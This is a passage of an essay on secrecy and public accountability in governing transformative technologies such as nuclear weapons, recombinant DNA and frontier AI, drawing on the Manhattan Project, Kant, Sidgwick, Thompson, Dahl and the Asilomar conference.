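# Secrecy and Public Accountability in Governing Transformative Technologies

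## What secrecy and accountability are

A transformative technology is one that could change the conditions of life for a whole civilisation, for good or ill. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example so far, and engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence may be others. Decisions about such technologies affect everyone, yet small groups have often made them in private. Political theorists, lawyers and scientists have argued for decades about when, if ever, this is acceptable. Their main concern is closed decision-making, in which a small group decides and outsiders cannot examine its reasons and evidence in time to affect the outcome.

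Secrecy and accountability are better understood as two separate things than as opposites, since less of one does not automatically mean more of the other. The American programme that built the first atomic bombs is a good example because historians now know a great deal about who knew what, and when.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the US Army's secret wartime effort to build an atomic bomb. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson wrote to Secretary of War Henry Stimson that by February 1945 the project employed about 120,000 people and had cost $1.2 billion. In the same document, *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Patterson (1945) complained of the constant problem of getting Congress to pay for the project without telling it what the project was. The Army drew the money from general engineering and production funds. Officials spoke to a few congressional leaders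 and gave appropriations subcommittees a vague account in closed sessions. A reporter interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* says that seven or eight of the more than 500 members of Congress knew about the project.

Many other members of Congress could tell that something large was going on. Constituents had told them stories of waste and expensive housing. Engel, a congressman on the military appropriations subcommittee, wanted to inspect a site, but Patterson talked him out of it. In February 1945 Engel threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that this was the Army's most secret and most important project, and that he himself did not know its nature. He advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy the congressman "for the time being".

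Harry Truman had met a similar refusal two years earlier. As a senator, he led a committee that investigated waste in defence spending, and in June 1943 it began asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, where the Army was building a plutonium works. Stimson asked Truman to leave the site alone, and Truman agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility. According to the US Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*, Truman did not know the Manhattan Project existed until President Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. By then he had been vice-president for almost three months. He received his first full briefing on 25 April, when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, brought a 23-page memorandum to a meeting of no more than 45 minutes. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility :: Documents*, finds it hard to imagine anyone absorbing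 so much new material in that time.

Soviet intelligence knew more about the atomic bomb than Truman did as vice-president. When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies. The spies succeeded even though the project's security officers handled more than 1,500 cases of leaked information and about 100 of suspected espionage, according to *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014). *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) describes an internal history, written in 1944, that wrongly concluded the officers had prevented any substantial loss.

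In May 1945 Stimson set up a small advisory group, the Interim Committee, to consider the bomb and postwar policy. At its meeting on 31 May the physicist Ernest Lawrence suggested that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. The history *The Manhattan Project* records that members discussed the idea over lunch and rejected it because the bomb might be a dud, the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area or shoot down the plane, and the weapon would lose its shock value. The committee favoured dropping the bomb without warning on what it called a "dual target", meaning a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Stimson passed its recommendations to Truman on 6 June. How well Truman understood the plan is uncertain. In his journal that July he described the target as "purely military", and Wellerstein, unlike most scholars, argues that he believed this.

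Meanwhile, some of the project's own scientists were objecting. On 11 June, seven of them at its University of Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, finished *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They asked the government to treat the use of the bomb as a question of "long-range national policy rather than military expediency" (quoted in Vaynman, 2005), and they wanted that policy to aim for an international agreement to control nuclear weapons. They also proposed revealing the bomb by demonstrating it over an uninhabited area in front of representatives of the future United Nations (La Radioactivité, *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan*).

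The Franck Report did not change the government's plans. The Interim Committee had already made its recommendation, and on 16 June its panel of scientific advisers reported that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945) did recommend that the government tell Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it. Whether Stimson ever saw the Franck Report is uncertain, according to the Nuclear Museum. Eugene Rabinowitch, one of its signatories, later remembered "a kind of soundproof wall" and said that one could write to Washington, or go there and talk to somebody, and never get any reaction.

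The Chicago scientists were insiders who had helped to make the bomb. Secrecy kept them from taking their case to the public, but it does not explain the lack of a reply from Washington, which was possible because nobody there had to answer them.

### Secrecy and privacy

The philosopher Sissela Bok gave the standard definition of secrecy in *Secrets* (1982). She defines keeping a secret as deliberately stopping another person from getting the information or any evidence of it (passage reproduced in Lee, *Bok: Secrets vs. Lies*). Because the concealment must be deliberate, a fact that nobody has bothered to mention, or that lies unread in a public archive, is not a secret.

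Bok's definition is morally neutral. She held that every lie needs a justification but that not every secret does. A reviewer of her book in The New York Review of Books gave the example of a child's birthday present, which the parents hide until the day. The reviewer also worried that "secret" was becoming a blanket term for matters better described as confidentiality, intimacy or dignity. That complaint is fair about family life but less convincing about government departments and companies, which have no intimate life to protect.

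Privacy is the idea that people most often confuse with secrecy. Bok defined it as protection from unwanted access by others, whether physical access, attention, or access to personal information. Dentith (2023), in *Secrets and Privacy*, draws the line slightly differently. A private person can usually just keep quiet, whereas a secret-keeper has to actively conceal something. Privacy also concerns personal matters, while a secret can concern anything. Dentith's examples are a mother's voting record, which is private, and a government's trade negotiations, which are secret. The distinction matters in practice because organisations sometimes claim privacy to get away with acting secretly.

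Dentith also treats secrecy as a three-part relation in which someone keeps information secret from someone else. "The bomb was secret" is therefore incomplete, because it omits who kept the secret and from whom. The Army largely succeeded in keeping the bomb secret from Congress but mostly failed to keep it secret from the Soviet Union.

### Deep and shallow secrets

A secret is shallow if people know it is being kept from them but don't know what it is, and deep if they don't know it exists. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew this distinction in 1988, and the legal scholar David Pozen later applied it to governments. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) illustrates it with an employee whose boss has held a closed meeting about her performance. If she knows about the meeting but not what the boss said, she can ask questions or start looking for another job. If she has no idea that the meeting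 took place, she can do nothing.

Usually, some people know everything about a state secret, others suspect something, and most suspect nothing. Pozen therefore treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree and measures it by how many people know that officials are hiding something, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they find out.

The second measure is the least obvious. Pozen imagines a Central Intelligence Agency plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. Telling a few Justice Department lawyers might end the plot, because their job is to enforce the law, while telling a few more intelligence officers would change little, because they share a background and a habit of concealment. Timing matters too. Pozen would still call the plot a deep secret if the public learned of it immediately after the killing, since by then nobody could influence the decision.

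Pozen uses the atomic bomb as a borderline case. In wartime everyone expected the government to be developing weapons in secret, but hardly anyone expected a nuclear one. Whether the secret was deep or shallow depends on whether one takes it to be the weapons development in general or the nuclear weapon in particular, and Pozen offers no general rule for choosing. It also depends on the person. The bomb was a deep secret to most voters, but the project was a shallow one to Engel, who could therefore threaten an investigation and make an Under Secretary of War come to see him.

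### Accountability

In everyday political speech, "accountability" can mean almost anything good about an institution. The public administration scholar Mark Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to check whether a given official was accountable. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, with several parts that must all be present.

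The actor is the person or organisation whose conduct is in question. The actor can be hard to identify in a large organisation, where many people handle a decision and no single person seems to have made it. The forum is the specific person or body the actor must answer to, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist.

The actor must be obliged to explain and justify its conduct to that forum. The obligation may be informal or even self-imposed, but an actor free to give whatever account it likes, or none, does not meet the definition. Propaganda and general announcements do not count as explanation. The forum must then be able to ask questions, including whether the information is adequate, and to pass judgement.

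Finally, the actor may face consequences. Some scholars think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough for accountability. Bovens sides with those who also require at least the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is merely providing information. He defines consequences broadly to include fines, a forced resignation, bad publicity, and a veto that blocks the decision. The forum need not impose the consequence itself. For example, an ombudsman usually cannot punish anyone, but can report to a parliament that can.

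Patterson's dealings with Congress had most of these parts. The actor was the War Department, and the forum was the House subcommittee that controlled its money. Two weeks before his February memorandum, Patterson appeared before that subcommittee to ask for more funds. The members questioned him. He told them how much the project had cost so far but declined to answer several other questions, and they did not object. They could in principle have refused the money, which would have been a serious consequence, but that power was of little use to them because they had no explanation to judge.

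Accountability faces a further difficulty when nobody can reverse a technology's effects. Bovens describes accountability as retrospective by nature, meaning that the actor answers after the fact. He does not count consulting people beforehand as accountability, because it lacks judgement and consequences. An inquiry after a catastrophe may punish those responsible, but it cannot undo what they did. Bovens also notes that officials who expect questions later tend to adjust their plans in advance, and that some parliaments make ministers justify their positions before they leave for a negotiation. For irreversible decisions, most of the value of accountability has to come from influencing decisions beforehand in these ways, or from a forum with a veto.

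### Five things that can be hidden

A group that develops a technology can hide at least five things about it: the project's existence, the technical recipe, the technology's capabilities, the risks the group knows about, and the reasons for its decisions. Disclosing one does not necessarily disclose the others. After Hiroshima was destroyed on 6 August 1945, the world knew that the atomic bomb existed and roughly what it could do. But the recipe stayed secret, and most archival copies of Groves's report on the first test still lack the line that gives the mass of plutonium in the device.

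Knowing a technology's risks is different from knowing how to build it. In April 1945 Stimson warned Truman in writing that if the atomic bomb spread unchecked, "modern civilization might be completely destroyed". That warning would not have helped an enemy build a bomb, yet the public did not hear it or see the Franck Report while the decision was still open. The Franck Report became widely available only in 1946, after officials had cut and altered some of its sentences.

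Reasons are harder to classify, because explaining a decision can reveal other things. The Interim Committee rejected a demonstration partly because the bomb might fail, and the Japanese government would have valued that information. Still, a general argument for keeping "the project" secret usually applies to only one or two of the five. The case for secrecy is strongest for the recipe, where true information can itself enable harm, known as an information hazard.

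The same five headings apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Much of the recipe here lies in the training methods and in the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. The weights are stored as files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the training. Developers also use systems inside their own organisations, often before or without releasing them to the public. This is called internal deployment, and during it outsiders may not know what a system can do or even that it exists.

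### Four hard cases

A ruler who announces every decree on the day of signing it and publishes the treasury's accounts is transparent, but is not accountable if no court or parliament may question the ruler. Bovens makes the general point that open information helps a forum, such as a court or parliament, hold someone to account, but cannot replace the forum.

A weapons laboratory can be accountable even if the public learns nothing. An inspector might be allowed to enter it, question anyone there and halt the work, but not to publish anything. The laboratory would still be accountable to the inspector, since Bovens counts independent inspectors as forums and vetoes as consequences. Whether that should satisfy the public depends on who appoints the inspector, whom the inspector answers to, and whether the laboratory has to explain itself. An inspector who can only halt the work has control,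 which Bovens treats as a broader idea than accountability. Congress never had an inspector of this kind for the Manhattan Project. The closest proposal in Patterson's memorandum was for two senators and two congressmen, chosen for their discretion, to tour the main sites for "a general view".

With the secret ballot, by contrast, secrecy seems to serve accountability. A vote is a personal matter, but the polling booth fits Bok's definition of secrecy because it actively blocks evidence of how people voted. In an election the government owes an account as the actor, and the voters judge it as the forum. Voters do not have to justify their judgement to the government, and if they did, the government could punish them for it. Philosophy Now's *Seeing Through Transparency* recounts how, in the glass-walled city of Yevgeny Zamyatin's novel *We*, the state has abolished the secret ballot for the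 sake of transparency, and every citizen openly votes for the incumbent.

The last case is a flaw in widely used software. A researcher who finds one often tells only the company that makes the software, then publishes the details once the company has fixed it. Until then, the flaw is a deep secret for users, who do not know that they are at risk. The practice as a whole is a much shallower secret, because anyone can learn that researchers work this way. Pozen argues that published rules about secrecy reduce its depth in this way, provided that what people hide under them is the sort of thing the public would expect. If the researcher sets a deadline for publication, the company has a reason to hurry, and its customers can eventually judge how it behaved. Without a deadline, the company could leave the flaw unfixed for years without outsiders knowing.

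## Must policies be defensible in public?

Most people would object to a software company that left a known flaw unfixed without telling its customers, even if no customer was harmed. They would object more strongly to a government that secretly exposed its whole population to a far greater risk.

The objection is that anyone who imposes a grave risk on other people owes them a justification they can examine, and secrecy prevents them from examining it. Imposing a grave risk in secret is therefore wrong unless there is a strong enough reason to do it.

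### Why people should be able to examine the reasons

It is not obvious that a justification has to be open to inspection, since a good reason is still a good reason if nobody else hears it. One argument for openness is that people are entitled to a say in what happens to them, and they cannot consent to a risk without knowing about it. The argument requires only that the people at risk could learn the reasons and then object, take precautions or vote accordingly. Requiring their full consent would be too much, because anyone who drives a car puts strangers at some risk without asking them.

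*What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality* (Cholbi 2020) gives a different reply, based more on evidence than on rights. Cholbi is writing about moral theories that some people ought not to know, but his reasoning carries over to policies. Whether a burden is reasonable depends partly on how heavy it is for the people who bear it, and they are usually the best witnesses to that. Outsiders cannot fully judge what it is like to lose a home or to watch a companion die in combat. Someone who allocates such burdens without consulting the people affected is therefore missing evidence. Cholbi grants that these witnesses can be wrong, as Dickens's Scrooge is when he finds ordinary moral demands excessive, but he holds that their testimony should count until someone gives a reason to discount it.

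This seems right about risk too. An engineer may know much better than the neighbours how likely a laboratory is to leak, but has no special knowledge of how much the neighbours would give up to avoid a leak. Pozen makes a similar point with an imaginary outbreak of a new virus. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, don't yet know how dangerous the virus is, and they say nothing for fear of causing panic and stigmatising the sick. Their silence may look wise if the virus turns out to be harmless, but they have decided alone whether preventing a panic matters more than letting people take their own precautions, a question they can't settle with their expertise in public health.

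The argument is much weaker against keeping technical details secret, because a government can withhold a reactor's design and still publish the chance of an accident.

### Kant's test

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for this kind of fault in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Actions that affect other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim", the principle behind them, "is incompatible with publicity", as translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005). To apply the test, one imagines announcing the principle behind a policy and asks whether the policy could still succeed. If everyone would predictably resist, Kant thought, it would be because the policy threatens them with injustice.

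Some of his examples are persuasive. Suppose a ruler makes treaties but intends to break them whenever the state's survival seems to require it. If the ruler admitted this, no other state would make an alliance with him. Or suppose a large state plans to absorb a small neighbour whose land divides its territory. If it announced the plan, other small states would unite against it.

Kant's example of rebellion is harder to accept. He argued that a people could not set up a ruler while openly reserving the right to overthrow him, because he would then not be the ruler. He concluded that rebellion is wrong even against a tyrant, although he held that a deposed tyrant suffers no injustice. The ruler, however, can openly threaten rebels with death, because nobody has the power to stop him.

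### Where the test goes wrong

The rebellion example points to a general weakness in the test. A sufficiently powerful villain can announce his plans and carry them out anyway. Kant acknowledged that someone with decidedly superior power has no need to conceal his plans, and he offered the test only as a way to detect injustice. A policy that fails the test is wrong, but one that passes is not necessarily right. This saves the test from contradiction, but it also means that the test is more reliable at detecting weak wrongdoers than strong ones.

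Kant also suggested a positive version, in which policies that *need* publicity to succeed are consistent with justice. That seems too generous. A threat to destroy another country's cities in reply to an attack needs publicity, since it can't deter anyone who hasn't heard it, but that doesn't prove the threat is just.

The test can also rule out acceptable policies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a state that plans a surprise raid on a local mafia. If the police announced the date, the mafiosi would hide and the raid would fail, but nobody would call it unjust for that reason.

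An obvious fix is to state the principle more generally. The police can announce that they sometimes raid suspected criminals without warning, and such raids will still work. But the legal philosopher David Luban, whose 1996 essay is a standard guide to the test, pointed out that the result then depends on how general the principle is. The more detailed the principle, the more likely that announcing it would defeat its purpose. Kant gave no rule for choosing the right level of generality, and a dishonest official can exploit this. Suppose judges secretly care about keeping the peace and only pretend to care about justice, because people more readily accept rulings they think are just. If the judges announced this, the pretence would stop working. But they could safely announce a vaguer principle, that institutions may pursue one legitimate goal while appearing to pursue another.

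Luban's own suggestion is more helpful. If a policy would fail once announced, that is a sign of injustice only if the people who would make it fail have morally good reasons for doing so. Small states that unite against a conqueror have such reasons, but mafiosi who run from the police do not. This gives the right answer in both cases, but it requires judging whose resistance would be justified, and Kant had hoped that his test would make such judgements easy.

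### Bentham and actual publicity

Kant's test is hypothetical, so an official can apply it privately and find that a policy passes without announcing anything. Zinkin (2016) reads Kant as committed to a stronger requirement, a moral duty not to keep one's maxims secret. Luban argued that officials are most likely to choose policies that could survive publicity if they expect those policies to be made public.

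Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, had argued for publicity on similar grounds. In his *Essay on Political Tactics* he held that power exposes officials to many temptations, and that public scrutiny gives them the most constant reason to resist. He needed to assume only that officials behave better when other people can see what they do, not that they are wicked. Publicity also matters after officials have acted. *Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* argues that elections are an effective form of oversight only if citizens have a right to the information they need to judge their officials.

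Bentham favoured the secret ballot because an open vote can expose the voter to pressure from someone whose interests conflict with the public's. He thought the value of publicity depended on who was watching and what they wanted, so he did not want it everywhere.

Officials can also respond to scrutiny by hiding more. Civil servants who know that citizens may request their documents sometimes talk instead of writing things down. This limits what publicity can achieve, but it is a weak argument for secrecy, because the officials most eager to avoid records are often the ones who most need oversight.

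### Sidgwick's defence of secret morality

Bentham was a utilitarian, meaning he judged actions by how much happiness they produce overall. Henry Sidgwick was also a utilitarian, but he concluded in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that an action that would be wrong to do "in the face of the world" could be right if done in secret. Kant's test seems to rule this out.

Sidgwick explained this by comparing celibacy with lying. Either would be disastrous if everyone practised it, but may be harmless or useful if only a few people do. Society can safely declare celibacy permissible, because most people will want to marry anyway. But if it declared useful lies permissible, the belief that lying is wrong would fade, and that belief is largely what keeps people from lying. So if some lies are justified, it may be best that few people know it.

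Sidgwick also argued that the opinion that secrecy can make an action right should itself be kept fairly secret, and that it might be best if ordinary people rejected it. He nevertheless published this argument in a book available to the public. Luban called the position "conspiratorial utilitarianism".

Bernard Williams gave the best-known criticism when he called the view "Government House utilitarianism". Government House was the usual name for the residence of a British colonial governor, and Williams had in mind an elite that governs people according to principles it does not disclose to them. The complaint is that such an elite, even if it is neither cruel nor mistaken, treats everyone else as people to be managed, who have no standing to question the real reasons for what happens to them.

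De Lazari-Radek and Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). They argue that consequentialism, the broader view that only results determine what is right, seems to imply that people should sometimes do in secret what they should not do or advocate openly. Some critics had objected that a secret morality is not a morality. De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that whether to publicise a moral justification is itself a moral question, so nobody can settle it by definition. Consequentialists can also accept that deception and elitism are usually, but not always, wrong.

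Brad Hooker, whose theory they had attacked, responded in *Publicity in morality* (2010). He defends the requirement that moral rules be fit for people to know, teach and use to justify their behaviour to others. A committed consequentialist may see no reason to accept that requirement. Cholbi designed his argument about evidence to answer this opponent. Even someone who cares only about results has to know how good or bad they are for the people affected, and a policy-maker who avoids asking those people is likely to misjudge the results.

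Someone known to believe in secret morality is also harder to trust. In *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, the economist Bryan Caplan suspects Singer of telling a "noble lie" about charity by asking people to give less than his principles demand so as not to put them off. Whether or not Caplan is right, Singer cannot easily rebut the suspicion, because he has defended the kind of reasoning that would permit the lie. A government that openly adopted Sidgwick's view would have the same trouble with every reassurance it gave.

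De Lazari-Radek and Singer are probably right that an act can be best only if it stays secret, since it is hard to prove that this never happens. But it does not follow that officials should be allowed to act on such judgements. Pozen observes that the utilitarian case for deep secrecy assumes that the people keeping the secret will pursue the right goals and choose good means. Sidgwick's "enlightened few" would have to do both. The political scientist Robert Dahl later questioned a similar assumption in criticizing guardianship, or rule by a supposedly better-qualified minority.

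### Publishing the rules for secrecy

Democracies face a practical version of this dispute. Voters may well want their government to keep some secrets, but they can't approve each one in advance, because asking them would reveal it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson compared this problem to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

*Democratic Secrecy*, first published in 1999 and reprinted as Thompson (2004), distinguishes a secret from the decision to keep it. The secret's content may stay hidden if officials justify the secrecy itself through an open process. Citizens or their representatives can decide publicly what kinds of information the government may withhold, who may withhold it, for how long, and who will check. For a police raid on the mafia, a public law would set out when the police may enter a building without warning, and only the date and address would be secret.

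This was a real demand on the American government of the time. Thompson reported that the government was creating more than three and a half million new secrets a year, and that even its rules for classifying information had been secret until recently.

Some forms of secrecy that look extreme can meet Kant's standard. Under freedom of information laws, an American agency may refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists if admitting its existence would reveal the secret. Lawyers call this a Glomar response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that it could pass Kant's test if the permitted grounds are open to public debate and someone checks how agencies use them. Sidgwick, by contrast, wanted to conceal even the fact that such exceptions exist.

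*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) argues that citizens can authorise a policy without knowing its content, because democratic authority does not depend on people approving the content of each decision. Citizens have to obey a properly made law even if they think it is mistaken. In the same way, they can authorise officials to make decisions within certain limits without seeing every decision. The argument does not extend to deep secrets, because a rule against seeking or revealing information can bind citizens only if they know the rule exists.

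The phrase "within certain limits" is the weak point, because someone has to check that the hidden policy stays within those limits. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* suggests disclosing secrets later as one way to check. Later disclosure may be enough for a trade negotiation, but not for a technology whose harm would be irreversible.

### A launch plan and an unacknowledged weapon

A nuclear launch plan has to contain secrets. An enemy who knew the codes, the timing and the exact targets might be able to prevent the launch or evade its effects, so a principle that included them would fail Kant's test for the same reason as the dated police raid. The rules around the plan can be public. Americans know that their president alone can order a nuclear strike, and they argue openly about whether that is wise. A government can also state whether it would ever use nuclear weapons first,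 and let a few cleared legislators examine the targets. Admitting that a secret plan exists reveals almost nothing, because every adversary already assumes it. Under Thompson's approach, the plan can be secret and still legitimate.

But that answer works better for citizens than for foreigners. The people living near the targets bear much of the risk but have no vote on the rules. Pozen says that in law and democratic theory a government owes less disclosure to foreigners than to its own citizens, even if its actions affect the foreigners more directly. The argument from imposed risk, however, applies to everyone put in danger, and Thompson's approach does not answer this part of the objection.

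A wholly unacknowledged weapons programme is harder to defend even to citizens. The United States has had "black" programmes whose existence and purpose are classified. Official reports mention that such programmes exist, which arguably warns the public, but this warning runs into the problem of generality again. Someone who accepts a secret Air Force aircraft has not thereby accepted a secret laboratory that is engineering a contagious disease. The aircraft mostly endangers its pilots, while the disease could kill people who never knew about the programme and so had no chance to object.

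Thompson's approach would mean little here unless the public rules described the kinds of danger that a hidden programme may create and named an outside body that officials must tell. The Manhattan Project would have failed that standard. Thompson himself accepted that some policies would fail if they received even general publicity. Pozen thinks such policies have no democratic justification. He argues that voters could not fix this by approving them in advance, because voting to let officials do unknowable things would be like voting to give up voting.

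The remaining argument, from necessity, is that breaking the rules of openness may occasionally be the lesser evil if a country's survival is at stake. Pozen does not dismiss it. But in a wholly unacknowledged programme, the people running it also decide whether the emergency is real and whether it has ended.

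## Should experts or the public decide?

The people who run a hidden programme can reply that they should judge the emergency because they understand the technology and the public does not. This is a form of the argument for guardianship, which critics of democracy have made since Plato and which also applies to open programmes.

### The case for guardianship

Robert Dahl wrote a well-known reply to this argument in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985). He drew on the book for a lecture that year in Chile, which was then a military dictatorship. The lecture, *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985), traces guardianship from Plato and Confucius to Lenin's theory of a party with special knowledge of the laws of history. Dahl conceded that abuse by brutal regimes does not refute the idea, since democratic ideas would also look poor if judged by their worst users. He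 also thought that nuclear weapons were the strongest case for guardianship, because few policies are so complex and none could harm more people.

Supporters of expert control argue that a majority vote can't settle questions of fact, such as whether a warning system might mistake a flock of birds for missiles. Democracies normally correct bad decisions by voting out the government that made them, but that works only if the country survives the mistake. When the first serious error may destroy the country, supporters argue, decisions should go to the people most likely to get them right, just as airline passengers let the pilot fly the plane. Most citizens lack the necessary expertise and have little reason to acquire it, since years of study would almost never change the result of an election.

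The comparison with a pilot supports the case for rule by expert guardians less than it seems to, because passengers leave the flying to the pilot but choose the destination and can decline to board.

### Dahl's reply

Dahl mainly argued that knowing how a weapon works does not qualify anyone to decide what to do with it. He listed five moral questions about nuclear weapons, drawing partly on a 1983 pastoral letter by the American Catholic bishops. Is nuclear war ever justified? Is it right to threaten it to prevent it? When, if ever, may a country use the weapons? Which targets may it attack? Is there a point at which surrender would be better than fighting on? A physicist can estimate how many people a strike on a missile base would kill, but that estimate does not settle whether killing them is permissible. Dahl saw no reason to think that the few people who had set American nuclear policy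 were especially good at such questions, and he suspected that their specialised work might even dull their moral sense.

A defender of guardianship could answer that society should look for guardians who are morally wise as well as technically trained. Dahl doubted that anyone could find them, because becoming an expert in one thing means remaining ignorant of others. He proposed testing anyone who claimed to have the complete set of skills by asking for their policies in a dozen fields and having specialists in each field examine the answers.

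Even technical advice rests partly on general beliefs about how the world works. When the United States decided to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, critics said, mostly from common sense, that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. By 1985 the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to single warheads. Dahl also cited the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, who had reviewed studies from many fields and found that expertise did little to improve predictions. However, that evidence is about forecasting and doesn't show that amateurs could do technical work such as designing a reactor.

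Judgements about acceptable risk combine facts and values, and Dahl thought they defeated the case for guardianship. He cited an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will save 200 of them. Another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the first programme, although both save 200 people on average. When the experimenters reworded the choice without changing its logic, most people chose the gamble, and sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones.

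Consistency would not be enough anyway. Dahl imagined two nuclear strategies. The first has a good chance of preventing war indefinitely, but a war would kill almost every American. Under the second, war is considerably more likely but would kill about a quarter of the population. In practice nobody knows the chances of war, but suppose they are 10 per cent under the first strategy and 30 per cent under the second. Expected deaths are then about 10 per cent of the population under the first and about 7.5 per cent (30 per cent of a quarter) under the second. An expert can calculate this, but has no special authority to say whether fewer expected deaths are worth tripling the chance of a nuclear war.

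Dahl also distinguished guardianship from delegation. Voters can take back a decision they have delegated, but people under guardians can recover their authority only by revolution. He argued that no authoritarian regime had found a satisfactory way to select its guardians or remove bad ones.

Dahl's argument is convincing against Plato's guardians, but it doesn't rule out the milder arrangement that most supporters of expert control want today, in which an elected government hands particular decisions to specialists. He knew that democracies had already gone far in that direction. In a 1953 essay excerpted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), he wrote that on atomic energy policy "the political processes of democracy do not operate effectively". Another of his arguments, that a people learns by making mistakes, is weak here because a country might not survive a nuclear mistake.

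In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko questions universal suffrage, arguing that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of. That premise is surely true, but it doesn't solve Dahl's problem of how to identify those people and keep them honest once they have power.

### Scarry on consent

Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, goes further than Dahl. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) she argues that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy because their nature makes it impossible for citizens to consent to their use. The idea grew out of her earlier book *The Body in Pain*, which covers torture and war. She wondered why prohibitions on torture are absolute while prohibitions on war always have exceptions. Her explanation, quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Scarry thoughts* (2014), is that torture involves "zero consent" from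 the victim, whereas conventional war allows many levels of consent. She thinks nuclear weapons are closer to torture in this respect.

Congress has to pay for a conventional war and soldiers have to fight it, and either can refuse. Scarry reads the US Constitution as deliberately requiring a president who wants war to get the consent of both Congress and the population. She finds the first requirement in Congress's power to declare war and the second in the Second Amendment, which most Americans know as the right to own a gun. But a president can order a missile launch without the consent of either.

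Business Standard's *Absolute power*, a critical review of the book, calls this picture inspiring but objects that Congress gave up most of its power over war long ago. That shows nuclear weapons are not the only cause of the problem, but the consent is still missing. A president who bypasses Congress to start a conventional war still needs an army, and soldiers and taxpayers have months or years to resist, while a nuclear war could be over in an afternoon.

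Scarry's argument is less persuasive about owning the weapons than about using them. Voters could arguably consent in advance to a policy of deterrence, as they can to the public rules around a launch plan. Foreigners would still have no vote, and *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* sets out the argument that this prevents any single state from governing nuclear weapons democratically. Testing alone can seriously harm people far from the capital. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* gives the example of French tests in Polynesia, where secrecy made it easier to expose thousands of civilians to radiation.

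### Are voters too ignorant?

Dahl and Scarry give reasons to distrust rule by a few, but neither shows that the public would decide well. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that the public often does not decide well. He relies on decades of surveys in which many American voters could not answer basic questions about their government. The usual explanation is that a single vote hardly ever matters, so few people study before voting. Brennan adds that many of those who do follow politics behave like sports fans and look for evidence that their side is right.

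Brennan compares the electorate to a jury that convicts someone without listening to the evidence. The defendant would have a legitimate complaint, and Brennan thinks citizens have a similar right not to be subject to an incompetent electorate. He suggests experimenting with "epistocracy", which gives better-informed people more political power, for example through extra votes. His argument, like the objection to imposing risks in secret, starts from what people owe to those they endanger, which he thinks is competence in the case of voters.

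The surveys are good evidence about how people behave in ordinary elections, but much weaker evidence about what they could do with time, information and responsibility. Voters' ignorance is also not always their own fault. In early 1945, even a diligent ordinary American could not have formed a view on the atomic bomb. Brennan's proposal has another problem, because a test of political knowledge might give extra votes to the most partisan people, whom he compares to sports fans.

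In the 1970s, scientists and lay citizens examined almost the same question within two years of each other, so the two groups can be compared.

### Asilomar: scientists decide

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 Berg chaired a conference at Asilomar, on the California coast, to discuss how to proceed.

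Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that Berg drew up the final list of about 150 invitees to the Asilomar meeting, some 90 of them American and the rest from twelve other countries. Nearly all were scientists, and a few were lawyers. Sixteen journalists could attend if they agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

For three days the participants listened to technical talks and argued over reports from three working groups. One dissenter, the virologist Andrew Lewis, refused to join the rest of the virus group in backing a fairly lenient report, and a day later the group issued an amended one with stronger safeguards. On the third evening the lawyers told the scientists that the public would insist on a say, and described what might happen in court after an accident. According to Fredrickson, this only made the scientists more determined to show that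 they could finish the job themselves. The organisers spent the night writing a statement. The participants voted on it by a show of hands just before lunch the next day, and only four or five opposed it. One of them, Stanley Cohen, protested that he couldn't support a text without seeing its wording.

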